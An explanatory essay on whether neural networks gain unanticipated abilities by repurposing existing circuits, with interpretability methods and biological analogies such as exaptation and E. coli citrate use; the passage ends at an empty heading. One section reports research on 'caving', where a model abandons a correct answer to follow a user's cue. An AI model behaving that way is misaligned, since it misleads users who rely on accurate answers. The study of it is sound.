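# Repurposing of Existing Circuits as a Source of Unanticipated Abilities in Neural Networks

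## What does it mean for a network to repurpose a circuit?

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a target, and in the process the network develops internal parts that no engineer designed. Sometimes a part that formed while serving one use later comes to cause a different behaviour, which is called repurposing. The biological counterpart is exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one use, or for none, comes to serve another.

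Whether networks repurpose circuits matters in practice because AI systems repeatedly turn out to have abilities their developers did not plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists this among the technical obstacles to managing risk, along with how little researchers understand about the inner workings of models. Inspecting a model's existing circuits could give some warning of new abilities if those abilities mostly reuse them, but there is much less to inspect in advance if training mostly builds new circuits.

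### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One of Meta's Llama models, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The last step converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs again to produce the next.

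The vector at a given position, as it changes from layer to layer, is the residual stream. Each layer contains two kinds of part that act on it. Attention heads move information between positions: a head assigns a weight to each earlier position and brings over information from those with the most weight. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are blocks of simple units called neurons, and they transform the information at one position. Both add their output to the stream and leave what was there in place. If h(ℓ) stands for the stream after layer ℓ, then

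h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, writes this sum out in full. The stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that heads and MLPs have written so far. Researchers can therefore ask what a single head contributes. The sum also leaves existing components open to new uses because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, the output of any component can influence any later one, even many layers on.

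Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are usually directions in the space of vectors. If a direction v stands for a concept, the projection of a vector h in that space onto v measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding v to h should push the output towards that concept. This works for many concepts but fails for some, which have curved or otherwise more complicated shapes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls features hypotheses about the variables a model uses, whereas heads and neurons are parts of the architecture.

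A component is any part of a network that researchers can study on its own, such as a head, a neuron or a direction. A circuit is a set of connected components that together cause a particular behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

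### Ablation, patching and steering

To show that a component causes a behaviour, researchers have to interfere with the component, because it could be active during the behaviour without causing it.

Ablation switches a component off by replacing its output with zeros, or with its average over many texts. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, studied short texts such as one in which Matthew and Robert have fun at school, and which breaks off after "Robert gave a ring to". The older model GPT-2 Medium completes it with "Matthew". Certain attention heads in late layers, called mover heads, attend to the right name and write it into the residual stream. Researchers can ablate one of these heads and check whether the model still predicts "Matthew". Barez and colleagues measure the damage with a necessity score, which is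 one minus the ratio of performance with the component off to normal performance. A fall from 90% to 30% accuracy would give a score of two thirds.

A component with a low ablation score may still be important. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which do little until an ablation removes the head that normally does the job, then take over much of its work. The paper cites one measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of what was lost. High scores can also mislead, since zeroing a component may do harm only because the component detects something very general, such as that the text is in English.

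Activation patching is more selective. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the internal activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then reruns the Colosseum sentence, replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation carried enough information to identify the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying an activation from a working run into a failing one tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the behaviour depends on the activation it replaces. If either of two heads is sufficient for the behaviour, breaking only one of them will not change it.

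Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to bring out a behaviour. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to find a steering vector for honesty, which is to collect activations while the model follows an instruction to be honest and subtract those collected under an instruction to lie. In a related demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic amplified a single feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour that way.

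### How a model acquires its parts

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes the resulting base model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses; this is called distillation when a stronger model wrote the examples. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

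Training on example responses can show a model a procedure that it would never have produced itself. Reinforcement learning has to start from attempts the model already makes, however rarely, because only attempts that occur can be scored. Reinforcement learning therefore seems more likely to reuse existing circuits, though long training in small steps might still build new ones.

Any claim about a component's history depends on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Some developers publish one after each stage. The Tulu-3 models, for example, went through supervised fine-tuning on 939,000 examples, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

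### Five origins of a new behaviour

Suppose a language model that once handled only stories now also writes computer code, and reliably fills in the right variable name (the label a programmer gives to a stored value). Suppose it also has an attention head that formed on fiction early in pretraining and copies characters' names. This head is hypothetical, loosely modelled on the mover heads in GPT-2. At least five different histories could explain the new skill, and the model's behavior would look the same in each case.

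When a network repurposes an attention head, the head keeps its old operation but receives new inputs. Suppose a head copies the names of characters in stories. If earlier layers begin to write the same direction on variable names that they write on character names, the head will copy both. Ablating it will then impair the network's performance on code as well as on stories, whereas before it impaired only performance on stories.

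Recombination uses more than one existing circuit. In a program, the right variable often depends on which block is still open, and copying alone cannot determine that. A second head that formed on dialogue might track which quotation is still open. If its output begins to guide the name-copying head, the two together can select the variable that belongs to the current block, which neither could do alone.

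Training may instead modify the head, changing its weights until it performs a different operation. The head used to copy a single token and stop, but now it copies the several tokens of a long variable name in order. Restoring the old weights is a direct test of whether this happened. The new skill should disappear if the head was modified, but a head that was merely repurposed should keep working.

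Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, ran this type of test on a real behaviour they call caving, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B". They took the attention heads most involved in caving and, in a post-trained model, replaced the weights that govern what those heads attend to and what they output with the base model's weights. Caving hardly changed. Post-training had evidently not stored the behaviour in those weights, but it could have affected caving through other weights, since the altered heads still received input from post-trained layers.

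If the network forms a new circuit instead, a different head that previously had no function starts copying variables, and ablating the name-copying head does not impair the network's ability to copy variables in code.

The last possibility is that the head was always a general-purpose component. It copied cities, dates and colours from the start, and researchers called it a name-copier because they had tested it only on names. In that case, code is just another kind of input, and the head's function has not changed.

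Repurposing and general purpose are the hardest pair to tell apart, because the answer depends on how one describes a head's function. Copying variables is a new use for a head described as copying characters' names, but not for the same head described as copying whatever carries a certain direction. It is sensible to judge by what the head demonstrably did at the earlier checkpoint. Barez and colleagues define a suitable specificity score, which divides an intervention's effect on one behaviour by its summed effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. At the early checkpoint, a score near one for names would mark a specialised head, and a low score would suggest a general one. The result depends on the choice of controls. If they leave out cities and dates, for example, a head that copies those as well as names could be mistaken for a specialised one.

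Examining a finished model isn't enough to establish that a circuit was repurposed. Merullo and colleagues found that many of the heads that copy names in GPT-2 Medium also copy colour words in a quite different task, so the two tasks share components. This sharing is equally consistent with repurposing and with the components being general-purpose, and we can't tell which explanation is right without earlier checkpoints.

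Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning only partly helps to distinguish repurposed circuits from new ones. *TuCo* (2025) uses an idealised picture in which a fine-tuned model consists of its old circuits plus new ones, and measures the new contribution by subtracting the pretrained layer's output from the fine-tuned layer's output on the same input. This is practical because it requires no knowledge of the circuits, but a modified head would show up in the difference just as a newly formed one would.

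### Abilities, tendencies and surprises

What counts as a new behaviour depends first on what counts as an ability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". They identify the model with its weights and architecture, and treat prompts, filters and other surroundings as background conditions, so failure under one prompt does not show that the model lacks the capability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one possible account based on a model's internals. On this account, a model can add if it contains any circuit that performs addition, active or not, so it may have the ability long before it first displays it.

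*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability as the probability of solving a given problem, with a lower threshold below which success is practically impossible and an upper threshold above which it is reliable. A model that goes from solving a problem once in a hundred attempts to solving it most of the time has improved in a useful way, but whether it has gained a new ability or become more reliable at an old one depends on where the thresholds are set.

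A tendency is what a model is inclined to do, not what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) observes that more ability always helps with a task, while too much of a tendency can hurt as much as too little. An investor loses money by being reckless, but also by being too afraid to act. Caving, or abandoning a correct answer to follow a cue, is a tendency, and it is easy to mistake when in training a tendency arose. Gupta and colleagues found that most base models they tested already follow cues in plain text. In the chat format, most of those models rarely answer correctly, so they have few correct answers to abandon. Fine-tuning one base model on about 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a cue, raised its caving in chat format to or above the level of the fully fine-tuned model. Testing only in chat format would therefore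 have led to the wrong conclusion that post-training created the behaviour.

"Unanticipated" also needs a reference point. An ability can be unanticipated in the sense that the training objective did not reward it. This standard is hard to meet for base models, since next-token prediction rewards anything that helps to predict any text. An ability can also be unanticipated by the developers, or by evaluators whose tests did not reveal it. Developers who put code into the training data would hardly be surprised that the model handles variables, but evaluators who tested it only on stories would be. Surprise is also not evidence of repurposing by itself, since a surprising ability may depend on entirely new circuits and a repurposed head may do something everyone expected.

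### Three forms of the hypothesis

The hypothesis that new behaviour comes from old parts, repurposed or recombined, is really three claims of very different strength.

The weak form of the claim is that repurposing happens, and one well-documented case would establish it. Researchers would need an early checkpoint where the component demonstrably caused the old behaviour and the new behaviour was absent, and a later checkpoint where ablation or patching shows that the same component causes the new behaviour. They would also have to use the tests above to rule out modification and general purpose.

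The middle form of the claim is that repurposing is common, which a collection of good cases is not enough to show. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample. To estimate how common repurposing is, researchers need to list new behaviours before looking inside the network, apply the same tests to each, and record the failures. They also need a baseline, because some overlap will occur by chance in a network with a limited number of parts. Gupta and colleagues provide a baseline for caving. In three models, the eight heads they selected reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, against at most 8% for random sets of eight.

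The strong form of the claim is that most new behaviour arises through repurposing. Testing it requires measuring both how often repurposing occurs and how much of each behaviour depends on the old components, since an old head inside a largely new circuit should not count as a full case of repurposing. Barez and colleagues' sufficiency score is a starting point. It divides performance with only the chosen components running normally by normal performance. The most informative experiment would remove the old component before the new behaviour appears and then continue training. If the behaviour still appears on schedule by another route, the model did not need the old component, and the component's presence would have been a poor predictor of what the model could learn.

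## How do old parts take on new functions in evolution?

Biologists have long had to separate what a trait does now from how it came about. Darwin gave an early example in 1859. The skull bones of a newborn mammal have not yet fused, and the seams between them (sutures) help the head through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles also have sutures, though they only have to get out of a broken egg. Darwin inferred that sutures came from the way skulls grow in general, not as an adaptation for birth, and that mammals later benefited from them.

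Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, took up this example because biologists were using "adaptation" in two senses. Some meant a trait that natural selection had built for its current role, while others meant any trait that now helps an organism survive and reproduce. Gould and Vrba proposed keeping "adaptation" for the first sense and calling a useful trait with any other origin an exaptation. By this definition, sutures are an exaptation for birth. Co-option is the process that recruits a trait to such a new role.

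Some exaptations had no use when they first evolved. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, explained this idea using the spandrels of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces between the rounded arches that hold up a dome. Any dome built on rounded arches will have them, whether or not the architect wants them, but the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that the building can seem to have been planned around them. A biological spandrel is likewise a by-product of other features, and it may or may not become useful later. Tyrannosaurs probably used their tiny front legs for something, but the legs may have shrunk only as a side effect of growth in the head and hind limbs.

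It can be hard to tell which feature was the by-product. Female spotted hyenas have enlarged genitals that look almost exactly like a male's, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet. The leading researcher on the species concluded that the female anatomy had evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba suggested instead that it was a side effect of high levels of male hormones, which might also explain why the females are larger than males and dominate them. In two related species, the females have lower hormone levels, lack this anatomy and do not dominate males. This fits the by-product explanation, but Gould and Vrba conceded that selection for the anatomy could instead have raised the hormone levels, with size and dominance as the side effects.

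### Feathers, lenses and a charge of redundancy

Feathers are the standard example of exaptation. *Archaeopteryx*, the earliest known bird when Gould and Vrba wrote, was fully feathered, but its skeleton was suited to only the simplest flight. Many researchers therefore suspected that feathers had first served as insulation. Gould and Vrba wrote that finding a small, feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that feathers came before flight. According to Live Science's *Exaptation*, the earliest feathers did belong to dinosaurs that could not fly. It is less certain whether those feathers were for insulation or for something else, such as display.

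Single proteins can change roles in the same way. Crystallins are the transparent proteins that bend light in the lens of the eye. *Interlocking of co-opted developmental gene networks in Drosophila* (Molina-Gil, Sotillos and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. One crystallin, found in all vertebrates, evolved from a small heat shock protein, which protects cells under stress. Another, found in birds, evolved from an enzyme that helps make the amino acid arginine.

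Some biologists think the word "exaptation" is unnecessary. Larson, Stephens and colleagues, in *Exapting Exaptation*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that the term distinguishes nothing, because every trait probably descends from an earlier version with a different use, which makes every adaptation an exaptation too. Most traits also serve several uses at once, and the balance between them shifts gradually, so there may be no moment when one use replaces another. Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015) gives the example of a penguin's wing, a wing for flying that natural selection modified for swimming. Ordinary adaptation seems to cover this case.

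The objection works against calling a whole organ an exaptation. Gould and Vrba had a partial answer, because they expected most complex traits to mix exaptations and adaptations. A co-opted structure is unlikely to suit its new role perfectly, so natural selection will modify it further. They called these later changes secondary adaptations. For example, the basic feather is an exaptation for flight, but the changes that improved it for flight are adaptations. Biologists can ask which features of an organ came before its new use and which came after, even if almost every organ contains some of each.

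The black heron of Africa hunts by spreading its wings over shallow water, and the shade helps it see fish. Its wings appear no different from those of close relatives that do not hunt this way, so the wing itself is an exaptation for shading. The posture seems to have a genetic basis and to have evolved for fishing, which makes it an adaptation. The distinction between exaptation and adaptation is also useful for neural networks, where an attention head could take on a new use before its weights change to serve that use better.

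### How a whole gene network moves

Co-option can also recruit many genes at once. Almost every cell in an animal carries the same genes, but different genes are active in different cells. A gene becomes active when certain proteins bind to a stretch of DNA that controls it, called a cis-regulatory element, or "switch" here. One gene can have several switches, each working in a different tissue or at a different stage of life. Some genes make proteins that bind to the switches of other genes, so one active gene can activate a series of others.

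*Wings, Horns, and Butterfly Eyespots* (Monteiro and Podlaha, 2009) describes how a series of genes, each activating the next, could become active in a new part of the body. Suppose gene X is active in the tip of an insect's leg. Its protein activates gene Y, whose protein activates gene Z. A mutation then gives X an additional switch that works in the wing. The wing now contains the protein from X, which binds to Y's existing switch, and Y activates Z as before. A change to one gene has made all three active in the wing. Later mutations can add genes to the network there or remove those that do nothing useful.

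This works only if Y and Z need nothing specific to the leg. Experiments on fruit flies show that some networks come close to meeting this condition. When researchers activated a gene called *eyeless* in tissue that normally becomes wings, antennae or legs, clusters of eye units grew there. But Molina-Gil and colleagues point out that in the wing, *eyeless* produces eye tissue only in cells that also contain a particular signalling protein, so the network still depends partly on its surroundings.

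Alternatively, each gene could separately acquire a new switch for the wing. This would usually take more mutations, and each would have to spread through the population by chance or because it was useful. The result could look the same as co-option, with the same genes active in the same order in both places. The gene *Distal-less*, for example, is active in the ends of insect legs, the ends of beetle horns and the centres of butterfly eyespots, but that alone does not show how it came to be active in all three. Sanetra, Begemann and colleagues (2005), in *Conservation and co-option in developmental programmes*, warn that patterns of gene activity are a particularly unreliable basis for deciding whether two structures share an origin. Similarly, finding that an attention head serves two tasks in a finished language model does not show how it came to serve both.

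Monteiro and Podlaha propose examining the genes' switches. If the network moved as a unit, genes in the middle of it, such as Y, should have one switch that works in both the leg and the wing. If evolution wired the genes separately, Y should have a different switch for each. The top gene, X, can't distinguish these possibilities because it needs a new switch in either case. To test a suspected switch, researchers attach it to a gene that produces a visible marker, insert the combination into an animal and see where the marker appears.

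A positive result can be misleading. The piece of DNA might contain two neighbouring switches instead of one shared switch, so researchers have to cut it down to the smallest sequence that works in each tissue. It might also lack a section that normally keeps the gene off. This may be why some switches of the fly gene *spalt* activated the marker in the leg, where *spalt* itself is usually inactive. A negative result can also be misleading, because a shared switch may duplicate after the network moves and the two copies may then specialise. Monteiro and Podlaha therefore expect the test to work best on traits that evolved recently.

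Similar gene networks sometimes have separate origins. Insects and vertebrates build their eyes with many of the same kinds of gene, but Monteiro and Podlaha conclude that each lineage probably recruited its own network rather than inheriting a whole one from a common ancestor. Their evidence is that flies and frogs use different members of the same gene family in some positions in the network, and those members separated before the two lineages did.

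The clearest positive case Molina-Gil and colleagues describe involves two very different organs in fruit flies. Fly larvae breathe through openings at the rear called posterior spiracles. Adult males of *Drosophila melanogaster* and its closest relatives also have a small hook, the posterior lobe, for grasping the female during mating. Ten genes from the spiracle network are necessary for the lobe, and at least seven of them use the same switches in both organs. In the two switches that researchers examined more closely, even the binding sites were the same.

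More distant relatives have the spiracles but no lobe, which indicates that the spiracles had the network first. The shared switches alone do not show this order. For a neural network, saved checkpoints show more directly which function a circuit had first.

Molina-Gil and colleagues then found part of the spiracle network in a third place, the testis. One switch activates a gene called *engrailed* both in cells around the spiracle and in testis cells that hold the sperm. When the researchers deleted this switch, the spiracles developed normally but the males were sterile because their sperm could not leave the testis. A hoverfly whose ancestors split from those of *Drosophila* about 100 million years ago has neither pattern of activity. The researchers infer that natural selection favoured the switch for its role in the testis, and that it became active in the spiracle only because the two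 organs share a network. The spiracle activity is in effect a spandrel, and the researchers could tell that it has no function there only by deleting the switch.

### Citrate and the long-term experiment

Fossils and living species give an incomplete record of evolution, but researchers can evolve bacteria in a laboratory and keep samples along the way. The biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain, and researchers have moved them to fresh liquid every day for decades. The liquid contains a small amount of glucose, which the bacteria need to grow, and about twelve times as much citrate. The citrate comes from a 1950 recipe meant for a different kind of experiment. *E. coli* cannot normally feed on citrate when oxygen is present, so this food went unused.

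The bacteria already had a suitable gene, *citT*, which makes a protein that brings citrate into the cell in exchange for a smaller molecule such as succinate. *E. coli* normally activates *citT* only when there is no oxygen. After about 31,500 generations, or roughly 15 years, a cell in one population acquired a second copy of a stretch of DNA that includes *citT*. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) explain in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that this placed a copy of *citT* after the promoter of another gene, *rnk*. A promoter is the stretch of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene, and this one is active when oxygen is present, so the cell could now import citrate.

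At first the cell could use very little citrate, because it lost a molecule of succinate or something similar each time it took in citrate. A later mutation activated *dctA*, another gene the bacteria already had, whose protein brings succinate back into the cell. The cell could then reuse succinate to take in more citrate. By 33,000 generations, descendants with both changes were using all the citrate and made up most of the population.

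The *citT* protein carries out the same exchange as before, and only the conditions under which the cell makes it have changed. An existing promoter and an existing gene together do something neither did alone. In the terms used for neural networks, this is closer to recombination than to repurposing.

Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, divide this kind of innovation into three phases. In potentiation, earlier mutations make the new trait possible or more likely without producing it. In actualization, a specific mutation produces a weak version of the trait, as the *citT* duplication did. In refinement, further mutations improve it, as the *dctA* mutation did. They report that none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability to use the citrate after 70,000 generations. Leon and colleagues note that all eleven still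 had both *citT* and *dctA* at 50,000 generations.

### Why did it take so long?

Blount and other researchers tested whether the bacteria took so long to use citrate only because the duplication is very rare. They revived cells from different points in the population's history, all from before the citrate users appeared, and let them evolve again. If rarity were the only reason for the wait, the starting point should have made no difference. Citrate use rarely evolved again, but it did so more often in cells from later in the experiment and never in cells from before generation 20,000, so something had changed in the population that made it more likely.

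Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, identified one of the potentiating mutations in *gltA*, the gene for an enzyme in the cell's central metabolism. The mutation weakens a signal that normally inhibits the enzyme, which helped the bacteria feed on acetate, a waste product they release while growing on glucose. When the researchers restored the ancestral version of *gltA* in an early citrate user, the *citT* duplication greatly delayed growth and was highly harmful, although it had made little difference to the cell's success when the mutation was present.

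Once cells could use citrate fully, the more active enzyme produced by the *gltA* mutation slowed their growth, and new mutations in the same gene reduced its activity to below the ancestral level. A researcher who had only the later bacteria would find an unusually inactive enzyme and could easily miss that the innovation had required a more active one.

Leon and colleagues measured how useful the first step would have been at different times. They placed *citT* after the *rnk* promoter in a small module of DNA and inserted the module into strains from across the population's history. They then grew each modified strain in the same flask as a version of itself with an empty module, and used the ratio of their growth rates to measure the effect on fitness. For the strain in which citrate use first appeared, they could compare cells with and without the original duplication, and found that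 the duplication gave an advantage of about 2.2%.

They had expected the step to become much more useful shortly before it succeeded, but the ancestor already gained about 1% from it, although this is close to the smallest difference the method can detect. More surprisingly, of 23 other strains from the period in between, 11 did worse with the module than without it, and five of those lost more than 20%. The heaviest losses are weak evidence about the lineage that eventually succeeded, because the four worst-affected strains were on side branches and had probably each acquired the problem independently. The changes on the main lineage were smaller, but they still prevented the step from succeeding for thousands of generations.

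| Strains on or near the main lineage | Effect of activating *citT* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The ancestor and two early strains | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| About 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| From 29,000 generations | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

Midway through this history, the population underwent the opposite of potentiation, which Leon and colleagues call anti-potentiation. Some of the mutations that made the bacteria better at living on glucose apparently also made importing citrate harmful. The *gltA* mutation was probably one of those that later reversed this effect. Potentiation in this population therefore largely restored an opportunity that the ancestor already had.

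Citrate use did not evolve at the start of the experiment, even though the first step was probably slightly beneficial then. Leon and colleagues attribute the delay to competition. Early on, many common mutations improved growth on glucose by much more than 1% or 2%, and cells with them would have driven out the first citrate users before a *dctA* mutation could arise. By 29,000 generations few large improvements remained, and activating *citT* had become one of the best steps still available. The researchers also considered whether other bacteria in the flask had created favourable conditions for the new cells. When they repeated the competition inside a sample of the whole population from generation 31,000, the advantage was only 0.9%, which does not support that idea.

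These obstacles did not limit what the parts could do. Quandt and colleagues describe bacteria close to the ancestor that could use citrate fully with only the *citT* and *dctA* changes. Conditions also greatly affected how long citrate use took to evolve. When researchers in other laboratories starved *E. coli* for days or weeks with citrate available, bacteria that could live on it appeared within eight weeks, sometimes in less than one. Leon and colleagues explain that a delay in growth hardly matters when the competing cells cannot grow at all, and that mutations that help with glucose are no use in those conditions.

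Researchers with a list of the ancestor's genes would therefore have known about both transporters, but they could not have predicted from it which population would use them or when. A part can exist for a very long time while a new use for it remains out of reach, and progress at the old task can put that use out of reach. Training a neural network involves no rival lineages, so competition may not play the same role there. But training also proceeds in small steps, each chosen for its immediate effect on the current objective. To forecast whether a network will put a component to a new use, researchers would need to know whether the component exists and whether the first small change towards that use improves performance at that stage of training.

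## How often can an organism do something it was never selected to do?

Feathers, crystallins and the citrate transporter show that co-option happens, but even a long list of such cases cannot show how common it is. To estimate a rate, researchers need a system in which they can examine every variant, or a fair sample, and count how many have abilities that selection did not favour.

One such system is metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that turns food into the molecules a cell needs to grow. Most of these reactions depend on enzymes encoded by the cell's genes, so a list of the reactions the cell can carry out roughly describes those genes. Researchers can use the list to calculate which foods would keep the cell alive.

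### Counting every metabolism

Hosseini and Wagner (2016), in *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism*, studied every metabolism that a set of 51 reactions can form. The reactions come from the part of *E. coli*'s metabolism that extracts energy from sugars and similar molecules. Each reaction is either present or absent, which gives 2⁵¹ (about 2 × 10¹⁵) possible metabolisms. A metabolism is viable on a carbon source if it can make 13 essential building blocks with that source as its only carbon. Hosseini and Wagner considered ten sources, including glucose, fructose and acetate.

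*Exhaustive Analysis of a Genotype Space Comprising 10^15 Central Carbon Metabolisms* (Hosseini, Barve and Wagner, 2015) predicts viability with a simulation called flux balance analysis. Let v be a list of the rates of all the reactions, and let S be a table of how much of each substance every reaction uses up or produces. In a steadily growing cell no substance accumulates, so Sv = 0. Among the rates that satisfy this equation and stay within certain limits, the method finds those that produce the most new cell material. One calculation takes about a hundredth of a second, so testing every metabolism this way would take more than half a million years. The complete map therefore depends on shortcuts. For example, if a metabolism is not viable on a carbon source, removing more reactions cannot rescue it, so its smaller versions need no testing.

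The exaptation index of a metabolism is the number of carbon sources it can live on besides one focal source. The focal source stands for the food the organism was selected to live on, and the ability to live on any other source is a potential exaptation. With ten sources in total, the index runs from 0 to 9.

Of the metabolisms viable on glucose, 95% have an index above zero. Most metabolisms viable on each of the other focal sources also have an index above zero, except those viable on α-ketoglutarate, a molecule from the middle of the cell's energy cycle. For α-ketoglutarate, the share is 38% and the mean index is 0.88. Acetate has the highest mean index, at 5.27.

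Some of these exaptations are close to trivial. Every metabolism viable on fructose is also viable on glucose, and 97.5% of those viable on glucose are viable on fructose, because cells break down the two sugars by much the same route. (The 97.5% is inconsistent with the 95% above, since any metabolism viable on fructose has an index above zero, but the discrepancy is small.) Only 11.7% of glucose metabolisms are viable on malate, and fewer than 10% on any one of the other seven sources. The average glucose metabolism can therefore live on fructose and less than one further source. Counting the two sugars as a single food would give a much lower rate. The enzymes do nothing new when the cell switches between the two sugars, so the nearest equivalent in a neural network would be a general-purpose component rather than a repurposed one.

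Even the low percentages are far above chance. About one in a hundred million possible metabolisms is viable on acetate, but among those viable on glucose the proportion is 0.23%, roughly 200,000 times as high. Six reactions are essential on every carbon source, but they account for only a factor of 64. The rest comes from other steps the two tasks share.

The relation is also asymmetric, since 33% of acetate metabolisms are viable on glucose. Hosseini and Wagner attribute such asymmetries to each carbon source's position in the metabolic network. For instance, cells make malate from fumarate, so a metabolism that is viable on fumarate is always viable on malate, but only 53% of malate metabolisms are viable on fumarate.

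### Do unselected abilities need spare parts?

Metabolisms with more reactions have a higher index. This is partly built into the simulation, where an extra reaction can add an ability but never remove one, and the metabolism with all 51 reactions is viable on all ten sources. The unselected abilities might therefore come entirely from reactions that the focal source does not require. To check, Hosseini and Wagner looked at minimal metabolisms, which lose viability on the focal source if any reaction is removed.

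| Focal source | Minimal metabolisms | Viable on at least one other source |
|---|---|---|
| Fructose | 146 | 100% |
| Fumarate | 456 | 100% |
| Glucose | 161 | 95.7% |
| Succinate | 348 | 87.4% |
| Lactate | 180 | 80.0% |
| Malate | 456 | 38.6% |
| Glutamate | 187 | 38.5% |
| Acetate | 76 | 21.1% |
| Pyruvate | 569 | 16.9% |
| α-ketoglutarate | 970 | 8.25% |

For half of the sources, then, most metabolisms have an unselected ability even when they contain no unnecessary reactions. Acetate metabolisms have the highest mean index overall, but only about a fifth of the minimal ones can live on anything else. Adding five reactions raised this share to over 60%, and adding 17 raised it to 100%, so most of their other abilities depend on reactions they don't need to live on acetate.

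Real bacteria may not keep such reactions for long. *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* (Szappanos, Fritzemeier and colleagues, 2016) points out that bacteria quickly lose genes that bring no benefit, partly because their mutations delete DNA more often than they add it. The minimal metabolisms may therefore be a better guide to living cells than the averages.

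### Larger networks and living cells

A real metabolism has many more than 51 reactions. In *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, Barve and Wagner (2013) drew on more than 5,000 known reactions, which form too many combinations to examine one by one, so they took a sample. They started from the *E. coli* network and repeatedly swapped one reaction for another at random, rejecting any swap that left the network unable to live on the focal carbon source. According to Quanta Magazine's *Evolution as Opportunist*, each network went through 5,000 swaps, after which its reactions were largely random apart from this one requirement. Barve and Wagner made 500 networks for each of 50 carbon sources.

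Of the glucose networks, 96% could live on at least one other source, but on average they could use only 4.86 of the 49 others, or about a tenth. The 96% figure will tend to rise as researchers test more sources. The mean number of additional sources varied widely with the focal source, from 9.75 for acetate to 0.27 for adenosine and 0.1 for deoxyadenosine. Networks viable on one source were more likely to be viable on another if few reactions separated the two, but the correlation was modest, at −0.42.

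These simulations assume that every food can enter the cell and that the cell activates every gene it has. Hosseini and Wagner defend the second assumption by arguing that evolution can change gene regulation quickly, even within laboratory experiments. But the change can also be slow, as in the bacteria that took 31,500 generations to activate a citrate transporter they already had.

Experiments on living cells avoid these assumptions. Karve and Wagner (2021), in *Multiple Novel Traits without Immediate Benefits Originate in Bacteria*, evolved *E. coli* on five antibiotics, with eight populations on each, for 100 to 200 generations. They then grew colonies from two evolved cells per antibiotic and tested the descendants in 236 environments, each containing a different substance that harms bacteria. They counted survival in an environment as a new trait only if both evolved strains could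 grow there and neither of two ancestral strains could.

Bacteria exposed to each antibiotic gained between 16 and 34 new traits, in 7% to 14% of the environments. Some of these traits are unsurprising, because resistance to one drug often protects against others that attack the same target. But that cannot explain all of them. Of the substances that bacteria from the azithromycin experiment had come to tolerate, 91% act in a different way from azithromycin, although for trimethoprim the share was only 23%. Genome sequencing suggested that the mutations behind resistance often produced the other traits too. These experiments are stronger evidence than the simulations, because real selection for one ability produced others as a by-product within weeks. But they still show only potential, because none of the new traits had yet been useful to the bacteria.

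### How much of the potential has evolution used?

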